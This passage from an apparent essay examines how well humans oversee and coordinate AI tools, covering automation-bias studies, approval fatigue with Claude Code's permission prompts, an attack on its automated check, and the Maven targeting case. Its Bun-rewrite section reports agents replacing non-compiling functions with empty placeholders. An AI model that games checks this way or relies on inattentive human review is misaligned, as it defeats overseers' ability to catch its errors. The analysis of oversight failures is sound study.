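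A more structured process helped much more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians with ordinary resources averaged 75%. Those who used the process averaged 85% when the AI's assessment came first and 82% when it came second.

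This process avoids the forced choice between two answers that The Atlantic described in radiology. The result is strong evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, since the AI alone scored 90%. The gap between that and the teams' scores was not statistically significant, so the clinicians may not have lowered the AI's accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it. The AI also did the reconciling, one of the harder parts of integration work.

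Microsoft automated the coordination entirely with its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked in an early version of the study. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

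The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult ones. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. A second language model had the full case file and released a fact only when someone asked for it. If someone requested a test that the file did not include, the model generated a plausible result. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of this model's responses, flagged eight as potential problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model graded the final answers.

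Microsoft published the full study in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 of the journal's cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

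| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Written medical cases, in Margondai and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with an AI synthesis, in *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Very hard medical cases, in IBTimes UK | 36.1% | 83.2% | none reported |
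| Emergency cases, in IBTimes UK | 46.8% | 80.3% | none reported |

Microsoft's headline comparison is between unaided doctors and the system working alone, so it tests neither augmentation nor synergy. The physicians also worked individually, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. Still, the 47-point gap on the hard cases puts them firmly in the category where the 2024 meta-analysis found that adding a person made the AI's results worse.

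The study also measured the effect of the coordination itself. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. The orchestrator raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. In the emergency cases, the orchestrator made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

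In diagnosis, then, dividing the job among specialized roles and reconciling their opinions improved a weak model a lot and a strong model slightly. If that holds for other work, careful coordination will help less as models improve, whether a person or an AI does it. A human coordinator could still contribute something the panel could not, such as knowing that a patient tends to play down pain, but a simulation built from written files gives a person little chance to use such knowledge.

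### Software developers and longer jobs

Software development is closer to the analyst's job than diagnosis is. A diagnosis takes minutes, while software development involves many steps, existing material and an uncertain goal. However, the best-known software trials measured only whether people did better with AI than without it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and according to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, they still believed afterward that it had made them 20% faster. A firm therefore can't tell whether its coordinators add value just by asking them.

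METR's earlier finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing from the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier for developers to decline to take part.

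The developers who worked most like human coordinators were the hardest to measure, because some ran several agents at once or worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and so could not say how long any single task took. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for those who ran several agents. A trial that times one task at a time can miss most of what a coordinator gains, because the gain comes from doing several jobs at once.

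Neither trial had agents do the tasks alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how they might have done, using internal data from the company's research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

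These figures can't show synergy either, because they don't compare agents with people who use agents. They do show that an agent working alone still failed at more than half of these jobs in October, which leaves plenty for a person to do. Agents handled 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A research manager could follow the recommendation from the fact-checking experiment by leaving the monitoring to agents and putting people on the rest. The manager would need to check for new figures often, because the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

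### What the experiments leave out

About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. A typical participant saw one case, received one piece of advice and gave one answer. The analyst with five tools spends days on a report and may change the question halfway through. Open-ended tasks, in which people created something, averaged a *g* of 0.19 in favor of synergy. This was not clearly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the −0.27 for choosing among options.

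The meta-analyses also exclude jobs that neither the person nor the AI can finish alone, because there are no separate scores to compare with the team's. These might include some of the jobs where people matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may have ruled out many week-long projects when AI systems were weaker. Agents that can finish longer jobs by themselves will make the comparison possible, but they will also be harder for a team to outperform.

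A fair test of the human coordinator would give an analyst and an AI orchestrator the same client's question and the same five tools. The orchestrator would get a transcript of the client's phone call, and the graders would not know who had produced which report. In a third group, the orchestrator could do the work and the analyst could review it at the end. Comparing the first two groups would measure what the human coordinator adds, and the third would show whether a final review provides the same benefit in less of the analyst's time.

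Even that experiment would probably miss rare, serious errors. Average scores count all mistakes about equally, but a client cares far more about an overlooked ban on the product than about a clumsy chart. Suppose the orchestrator makes a disastrous error in one report out of 500 and the analyst would catch half of these. Keeping the analyst would raise the share of reports without such an error from 99.8% to 99.9%. Researchers would need about 23,500 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, far more than the 629 cases in Microsoft's two medical sets combined.

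Yet such errors could decide whether the analyst is worth paying. The analyst prevents one disaster per 1,000 reports. If a disaster costs the consultancy €200,000, that saves an average of €200 per report, which is less than a day of the analyst's time costs. If a disaster costs €2 million, it saves €2,000 per report, and the consultancy should probably keep the analyst even if the orchestrator's reports are slightly better on average. This calculation assumes that the analyst catches half of the disasters, including those that the tools present without any caveat.

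## What human coordinators can and cannot oversee

The analyst may catch fewer than half of the disastrous reports. Supporters of human coordination reasonably argue that someone who handles every result should notice when one is wrong. Experiments on people who check AI output are less encouraging, although most tested people who saw one result at a time and had no part in producing it.

### The argument for oversight

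The argument starts with each tool's limits. In the cargo-bike project, the search tool has no access to the client's finances and the drafting tool can't order another search, so no tool can pursue a plan across the whole job. An error, or an aim that nobody intended, stays inside one task until someone passes the result on.

The results also pass between tools as tables, charts and text, which the analyst can read, and nothing happens to them until the analyst acts. Finally, the report has the analyst's name on it, so the client knows whom to hold responsible for a bad recommendation, and the analyst has a reason to prevent one.

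Technology companies make similar promises about AI agents. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that could book restaurants and buy tickets but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details.

Each step of the argument for human coordinators has a weakness. Five tools that are copies of one general model may all make the same mistake. A readable table doesn't show which rows the cleaning tool dropped. An analyst with three reports due can forward a result without reading it. Putting the coordinator's name on the report may only determine who takes the blame. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight rules let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility for faulty algorithms onto junior staff.

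At most, then, the argument establishes that a person has a chance to catch an error.

### What a checkpoint needs

To catch and stop an error, a reviewer needs information that could reveal it, the competence to recognize it, time to look, the authority to refuse, and a reason to use that authority. Margondai and colleagues give a similar list and warn that a rule requiring a human in the loop regulates only "the appearance of control" if it leaves out these conditions.

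Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, a restriction that an agency can get around by having an employee click "approve". Another 14 emphasize the employee's freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Only seven call for "meaningful" involvement, and none defines it precisely. These seven suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

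Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The authority to reject an AI's output is the easiest condition to meet, but it achieves little on its own. The radiologists, recruiters and software testers in the following experiments all had it.

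### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

A radiologist reading a mammogram has the image, years of training and the final word. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether that is enough to catch an AI system's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

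| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap overstates the harm because everyone received suggestions, so it includes the benefit of good advice as well as the damage from bad advice.

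AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small 2026 study in which ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the tool failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the cases in which the tool marked healthy tissue, 39% instead of 21%. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed.

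The study had only ten readers, and all of them worked without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. Still, the pattern matters for anyone coordinating tools, because people can investigate a warning and dismiss it but have much more trouble catching an error when a tool gives no warning. For example, the search tool might return a list of Polish safety rules that looks complete but is missing one.

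### When better AI gets less scrutiny

A reviewer's reason to check weakens as the AI improves. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice about effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the worker. Checking guarantees a correct decision but costs *C* in effort, while accepting the AI's answer costs nothing and is right with probability *p*. The worker checks only if

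1 − *C* > *p*

Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worth the effort, and every decision is correct. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the worker stops checking and 15% of decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to worse results. The model's assumption that a check always finds the truth exaggerates this effect, but real workers face the same incentive. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a worker will check only if the burden of checking is less than 1% of what a correct decision is worth *to the worker*, however much the client stands to lose.

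Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a post that required mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international skills survey that included a math test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters had either no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate or one that was 85% accurate, and they knew which they had.

Recruiters were much less attentive when they had the stronger AI. They spent about 19 seconds on each application and followed the AI's advice 74% of the time, compared with about 30 seconds and 53% for recruiters with the weaker AI.

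The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the stronger one, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two AI groups (*p* ≈ 0.5). The weaker AI's advantage was borderline significant (*p* ≈ 0.05) only on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He also points out that the stronger AI alone would have scored 85%, about 11 points higher than the recruiters who used it.

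A third AI in the experiment gave the correct answer every time. The recruiters who used it knew it was almost always right, but they still overruled it about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people look less carefully when they expect the AI to be right, but it gives firms little reason to buy a less accurate one. The recruiters' overrides were often mistakes, and more time and effort might not have prevented them.

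### Skills that fade without practice

The problem of monitoring automation is older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators of automated industrial plants who had to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

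Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over, and they take over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who steps in suddenly can't prepare this way.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that firms install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are good. She called this "an impossible task". She argued that if an operator has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them in a way and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Producing the readable results in the oversight argument can therefore make the system less efficient.

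Later evidence supports part of her account. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots in automated cockpits keep most of their manual skills but become worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. They also describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics noted that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, so the loss of skill is plausible but unproven.

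The analyst with five tools should stay in better practice than someone who only approves finished reports, but that practice is in integrating the tools' outputs. An analyst who hasn't estimated a growth rate by hand for three years may not recognize a bad estimate from the analysis tool.

### Approval fatigue

Software developers now do a faster version of the plant operator's job. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

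Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run commands. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully users check requests, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

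Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had refused six of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment. A developer guarding a company's customer database would probably be more careful, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even so, a 13.6% detection rate for obvious dangers is far below the 50% the analyst would need.

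The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they wanted something else, even if it contains no error, but they evidently engage with plans more than with a long series of commands. A plan is about what they want, which they know better than the AI does, and it arrives once instead of every few seconds. This suggests that people are more useful at dividing the job and deciding what to do with the results than at approving individual risky actions, which is the role they would have at firms that hope to automate the coordination.

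### A thousand outputs and sixteen hours

Suppose a firm's AI tools produce 1,000 outputs a day, ten of which are seriously wrong. Two employees reviewing for eight hours each have 960 minutes to catch the errors. They could spend one minute on each of 960 outputs, or five minutes on each of 192.

Suppose a one-minute look catches 15% of the serious errors it covers, which is close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and a five-minute review catches 80%. If the employees choose outputs at random, then on an average day

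errors caught = 10 × share of outputs reviewed × detection rate

| How they spend the 16 hours | Errors among the outputs reviewed | Detection rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on each of 960 | 9.6 | 15% | 1.4 |
| One minute on each of 960, with sharper reviewers | 9.6 | 30% | 2.9 |
| Five minutes on each of 192, at random | 1.9 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Five minutes on each of 192, chosen by a filter that finds six of the ten errors | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

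If the outputs for careful review are chosen at random, the careful review and the quick look do about equally badly, each letting more than eight errors through. The careful review covers a fifth as many outputs, so it catches more errors only if its detection rate is more than five times as high. If a quick look catches more than 20% of errors, even a perfect five-minute review of 192 random outputs will catch fewer.

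The quick look would also require each employee to make 480 decisions in a shift, with an error in about one of every hundred outputs. Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain such monotonous watching. If employees mistakenly rejected 2% of good outputs, the team would raise about 19 false alarms a day for 1.4 real errors.

Reviewing every output for five minutes would take 83 hours a day, which is more than ten employees' work, and would still miss two errors. Choosing the right outputs to review helps far more than changing how long each review takes.

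### Errors that no single output reveals

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer can find an error by examining the output that contains it, but some errors arise only when individually correct outputs are combined.

Suppose the search tool for the Polish market report finds the trade association's figure of 40,000 cargo bikes a year, which includes leased bikes, but misses the statistics office's figure of 21,000 sold. Another search correctly finds an average shop price of €4,000. The analysis tool multiplies the two and estimates that shops sell €160 million of cargo bikes a year. The real figure is €84 million. A reviewer who checks the number of bikes against the association's website will find that it matches, and the price and the multiplication are also correct. The mistake is applying the shop price to a number that includes leased bikes.

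Software has similar problems. Anthropic notes that uploading code can be routine or a serious leak depending on where it goes, even when nothing is wrong with the code or the command. Its automated check now tests whether the destination is public or private before the upload runs.

Reviewing more outputs one by one is a poor way to catch conflicts between them. A job with *n* outputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so five outputs have ten pairs and 50 outputs have 1,225. If the employees in the invented firm review a random 192 of the 1,000 outputs, the sample will include both halves of a given conflicting pair less than 4% of the time. Even then, one employee might review the number of bikes and the other the price, so neither would see the conflict.

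The strongest case for giving human coordinators a role in oversight is that they may catch errors of combination. The analyst who moved both figures from one tool to the next has seen both sources and may remember that the association's website mentioned leasing, while someone who approves only the finished report has seen neither. But the experiments on automation bias and approval fatigue didn't test this kind of error, so the analyst's advantage is still a plausible guess. An AI orchestrator that keeps every source in context could also compare the definitions, without getting tired.

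### The Maven system and the school in Minab

When the US military used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, people still formally made the decisions, but the number of decisions grew enormously. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It helps staff identify and rank targets, suggests weapons and prepares strike plans. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

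US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days.

On the first day, February 28, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are higher. The school had once been inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016. The school had a website. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

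The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so the account of what went wrong inside the military depends on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarizes their account. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. When diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site and remained highly confident that it was military. The Central Command team responsible for preventing civilian harm, which the military had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site.

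How much Maven contributed is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, while retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials claim some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

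*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, based on former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They think the site probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. They also think human analysts missed the changes, and that AI that compared old and new images, or just an internet search, might have prevented the strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) also blames the institution, and points to mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

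These accounts are partly compatible, since some people could have left the record out of date and others could later have trusted the software to notice. Either way, if the officials are right, the reviewers had authority and expertise, but they lacked time and the one piece of information that mattered, and they had no reason to doubt what they saw.

More reviewers would not have fixed that. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, it gets past all of them only 3% of the time, but if they all rely on the same outdated record, it can get past them every time. The mistake also resembles an error of combination, since the problem was visible only when someone compared the target's entry with the 2019 note. The case shows that several human approvals can provide very little oversight, but not whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common per strike.

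### How to make review work better

An *escalation rule* sends a case to a person when it meets some condition, such as a large sum of money, a permanent deletion or two sources that disagree. In the invented firm, a good filter raised errors caught from 1.5 to 4.8 without any extra staff time. But nobody looks at the errors it doesn't flag, and the mammography results suggest that people are easily reassured when a tool flags nothing.

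*Sampling* helps cover that gap. The firm's employees could spend 12 hours on 144 flagged outputs and four hours on 48 chosen at random from the rest. If the flagged group contains five of the ten errors, they will catch four a day in that group, but only about one a week in the random sample. The random sample is nearly useless for catching errors directly, but each error it finds shows what the filter misses, and fixing the cause may prevent many more.

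Larger samples also reveal when a tool gets worse. If the employees carefully reviewed 192 random outputs a day, they would find about eight errors in a five-day week at the usual error rate, and about 23 if the rate tripled. They would notice the change within days, even though they would miss most of the individual errors.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The firm can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it plants some errors, and by removing those errors before anyone uses the results. Ten planted errors a day would give 200 tests in a month, enough to estimate a 50% detection rate to within about seven percentage points. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine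 Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing people after long exposure to a system, because in his research those who had come to rely on AI missed even obvious errors.

*Independent second tools* can check far more outputs than people can, but a second copy of the same model with the same data may repeat the first copy's mistake. Different information matters as much as a different model. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check, Anthropic reduced the share of attacks the check missed from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more context about the systems it was protecting. After the Minab strike, Palantir built a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and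 send any mismatch to a person.

Second tools are probably the most effective of these measures, but they weaken the case for human checkpoints. If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch few of the rest, a firm concerned only with safety has little reason to ask a person about each command and more reason to ask about goals, conflicts between sources, and facts that no system has recorded.

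People need *protected review time* to do that well. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them, so a reviewer's pay or rating should not depend on the number of approvals. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice, or a simulator where that is impossible. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the AI's confidence and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability is unlikely to help reviewers who have one minute per case, and stated confidence helps only if it is accurate.

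All of this takes time away from production. If each of the firm's two employees spends an hour a day practicing without AI, the team completes 24 fewer careful reviews. Checking results properly also reduces the number of agents a coordinator can keep busy.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, Green wants it to publish evidence that its form of human oversight works and to win public approval. Without that evidence, in his view, the agency should not use the algorithm for those decisions, even with a person in charge. Before telling clients that a person has checked a report, a consultancy could similarly test how many planted errors its analysts catch.

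## How human coordination limits speed and output

The coordinator's review and integration work takes up a larger share of the total time as the tools get faster. Suppose the cargo-bike report takes ten working days, nine for the tools' work and one for the analyst's integration work. If new tools do their part 20 times faster, the nine days shrink to 0.45, but the analyst still needs a day. The report then takes 1.45 days, so the whole job is only 6.9 times faster.

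This is an example of *Amdahl's law*. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect, because some of the work can't use them. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 20, so the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.045) = 6.9. Even if the tools took no time, the analyst's part would still take a day, so the speedup can't exceed 10.

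Faster tools also change what is worth improving next. The analyst's day was 10% of the original ten days, but it is 69% of the new total. Doubling the tools' speed again would save less than a quarter of a day, while doubling the analyst's speed would save half a day. An AI orchestrator that did the analyst's part 20 times faster would cut the total to half a day.

The analyst's day of work may get shorter or longer. Preparing the next step while the tools run can shorten the job. But when searches take minutes, the analyst may order more of them, and each one adds results to read and reconcile. Office hours also cause delays. A result that arrives at 6 p.m. sits unused for 15 hours if the analyst starts at 9 a.m., while an orchestrator could use it immediately.

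### How many agents one person can keep busy

Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but an analyst can start a second report while the tools work on the first. Researchers who study how people supervise robots use *fan-out* for the number of machines, or AI agents, that one person can keep usefully at work. If an agent runs unattended for a time *N* and then needs a person's attention for a time *I*, then

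fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, one person can manage four such agents, a fan-out of four. While one runs, the person can spend ten minutes on each of the other three.

Longer runs raise fan-out only if the time needed for review grows more slowly than the runs do.

| Unattended run | Attention needed | Fan-out | Agent work per hour of attention |
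|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 25 | 24 hours |
| 4 hours | 40 minutes | 7 | 6 hours |
| 4 hours | 80 minutes | 4 | 3 hours |

In the last row, the agent works alone for eight times as long as in the first, but it also leaves eight times as much to review, so the person can't run any more agents than in the first row.

A high fan-out doesn't always mean high output. With the old tools, each report needed nine days of unattended work and one day of attention, so the analyst could have ten reports in progress. With the new tools, fan-out falls to 1.45. A fully occupied analyst finishes one report per working day in both cases. Clients get answers sooner, but the consultancy can't serve more clients unless it hires another analyst or reduces the attention each report needs.

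The formula also describes the best case, in which agents finish one at a time, when the person is free. In practice, several may finish together, and at other times the person has nothing to do. If the 30 minutes and ten minutes are averages, and actual times vary as in the standard queueing model, four agents get about 21% less done than the formula implies. The person also has to remember what each agent was doing, so each agent needs more attention.

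Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and OpenAI puts the 90th percentile at $23,000.

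These numbers measure how busy the agents were, which can be very different from how much useful work they did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The elevenfold rise may mean that agents need less supervision than in May, or that people are supervising them too little.

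### What longer time horizons mean for the coordinator

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's latest estimates (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would be ten times longer in a year.

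METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Using 27 hours as *N* in the fan-out formula would therefore be a mistake. Suppose an agent does a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours, and a person can review the result in 2.7 hours, a tenth of the time the task would take them. Fan-out is then only three. Since half the attempts fail, each success takes an average of 5.4 hours of review. That is still a fifth of the time the person would need to do the task by hand, provided they can tell the successes from the failures.

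A good coordinator can improve on this by learning which tasks an agent will fail. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR found that, among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance on each. A coordinator who knew which tasks were hopeless could keep them away from the agent and save the review time.

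AI agents perform much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam collects data from inside Google and OpenAI. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment Naam made for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. METR's 27 hours isn't directly comparable because it is for 50% success. For 80% success, Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

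Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It hires skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project well might finish the same task several times faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, while a task at a company may depend on an old conversation or an unwritten preference. Supplying that context is part of integration work, so the companies' figures are a better guide to how often a coordinator must step in.

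### A software rewrite in 11 days

Even so, one engineer has coordinated far more AI work than he could review himself. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he and up to 64 copies of Claude did the job in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

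If Sumner is right, the job went about 33 times faster, so by Amdahl's law any human work that stayed the same took at most about 3% of the original time. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not a neutral judge of Claude, but the new version of Bun works well enough that Claude Code has run on it since June.

Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change, and another made the corrections. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one. Sumner did not read everything himself. The full change added more than a million lines, and one careful reader, at 500 lines an hour, would have needed 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

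Sumner's own work was mostly dividing the job and deciding how to do it. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days he watched the output for problems, and when the agents went wrong he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, when functions would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

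The port suited this approach unusually well because the old program defined the correct behavior. The port still introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The cargo-bike analyst has no earlier report to test the new one against, so replacing the analyst's review with automatic tests would be much harder.

The speedup is a rough estimate, because Sumner guessed how long the work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. But Sumner's guess would have to be too high by a factor of more than 30 to erase the gain.

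### Why the scarce input becomes expensive

Faster tools also change what a report costs. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows more slowly than elsewhere the *Baumol effect*. A person who coordinates AI tools is in a similar position, because their productivity grows more slowly than the tools' does.

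How much this limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. A simple formula with an elasticity of one half shows how:

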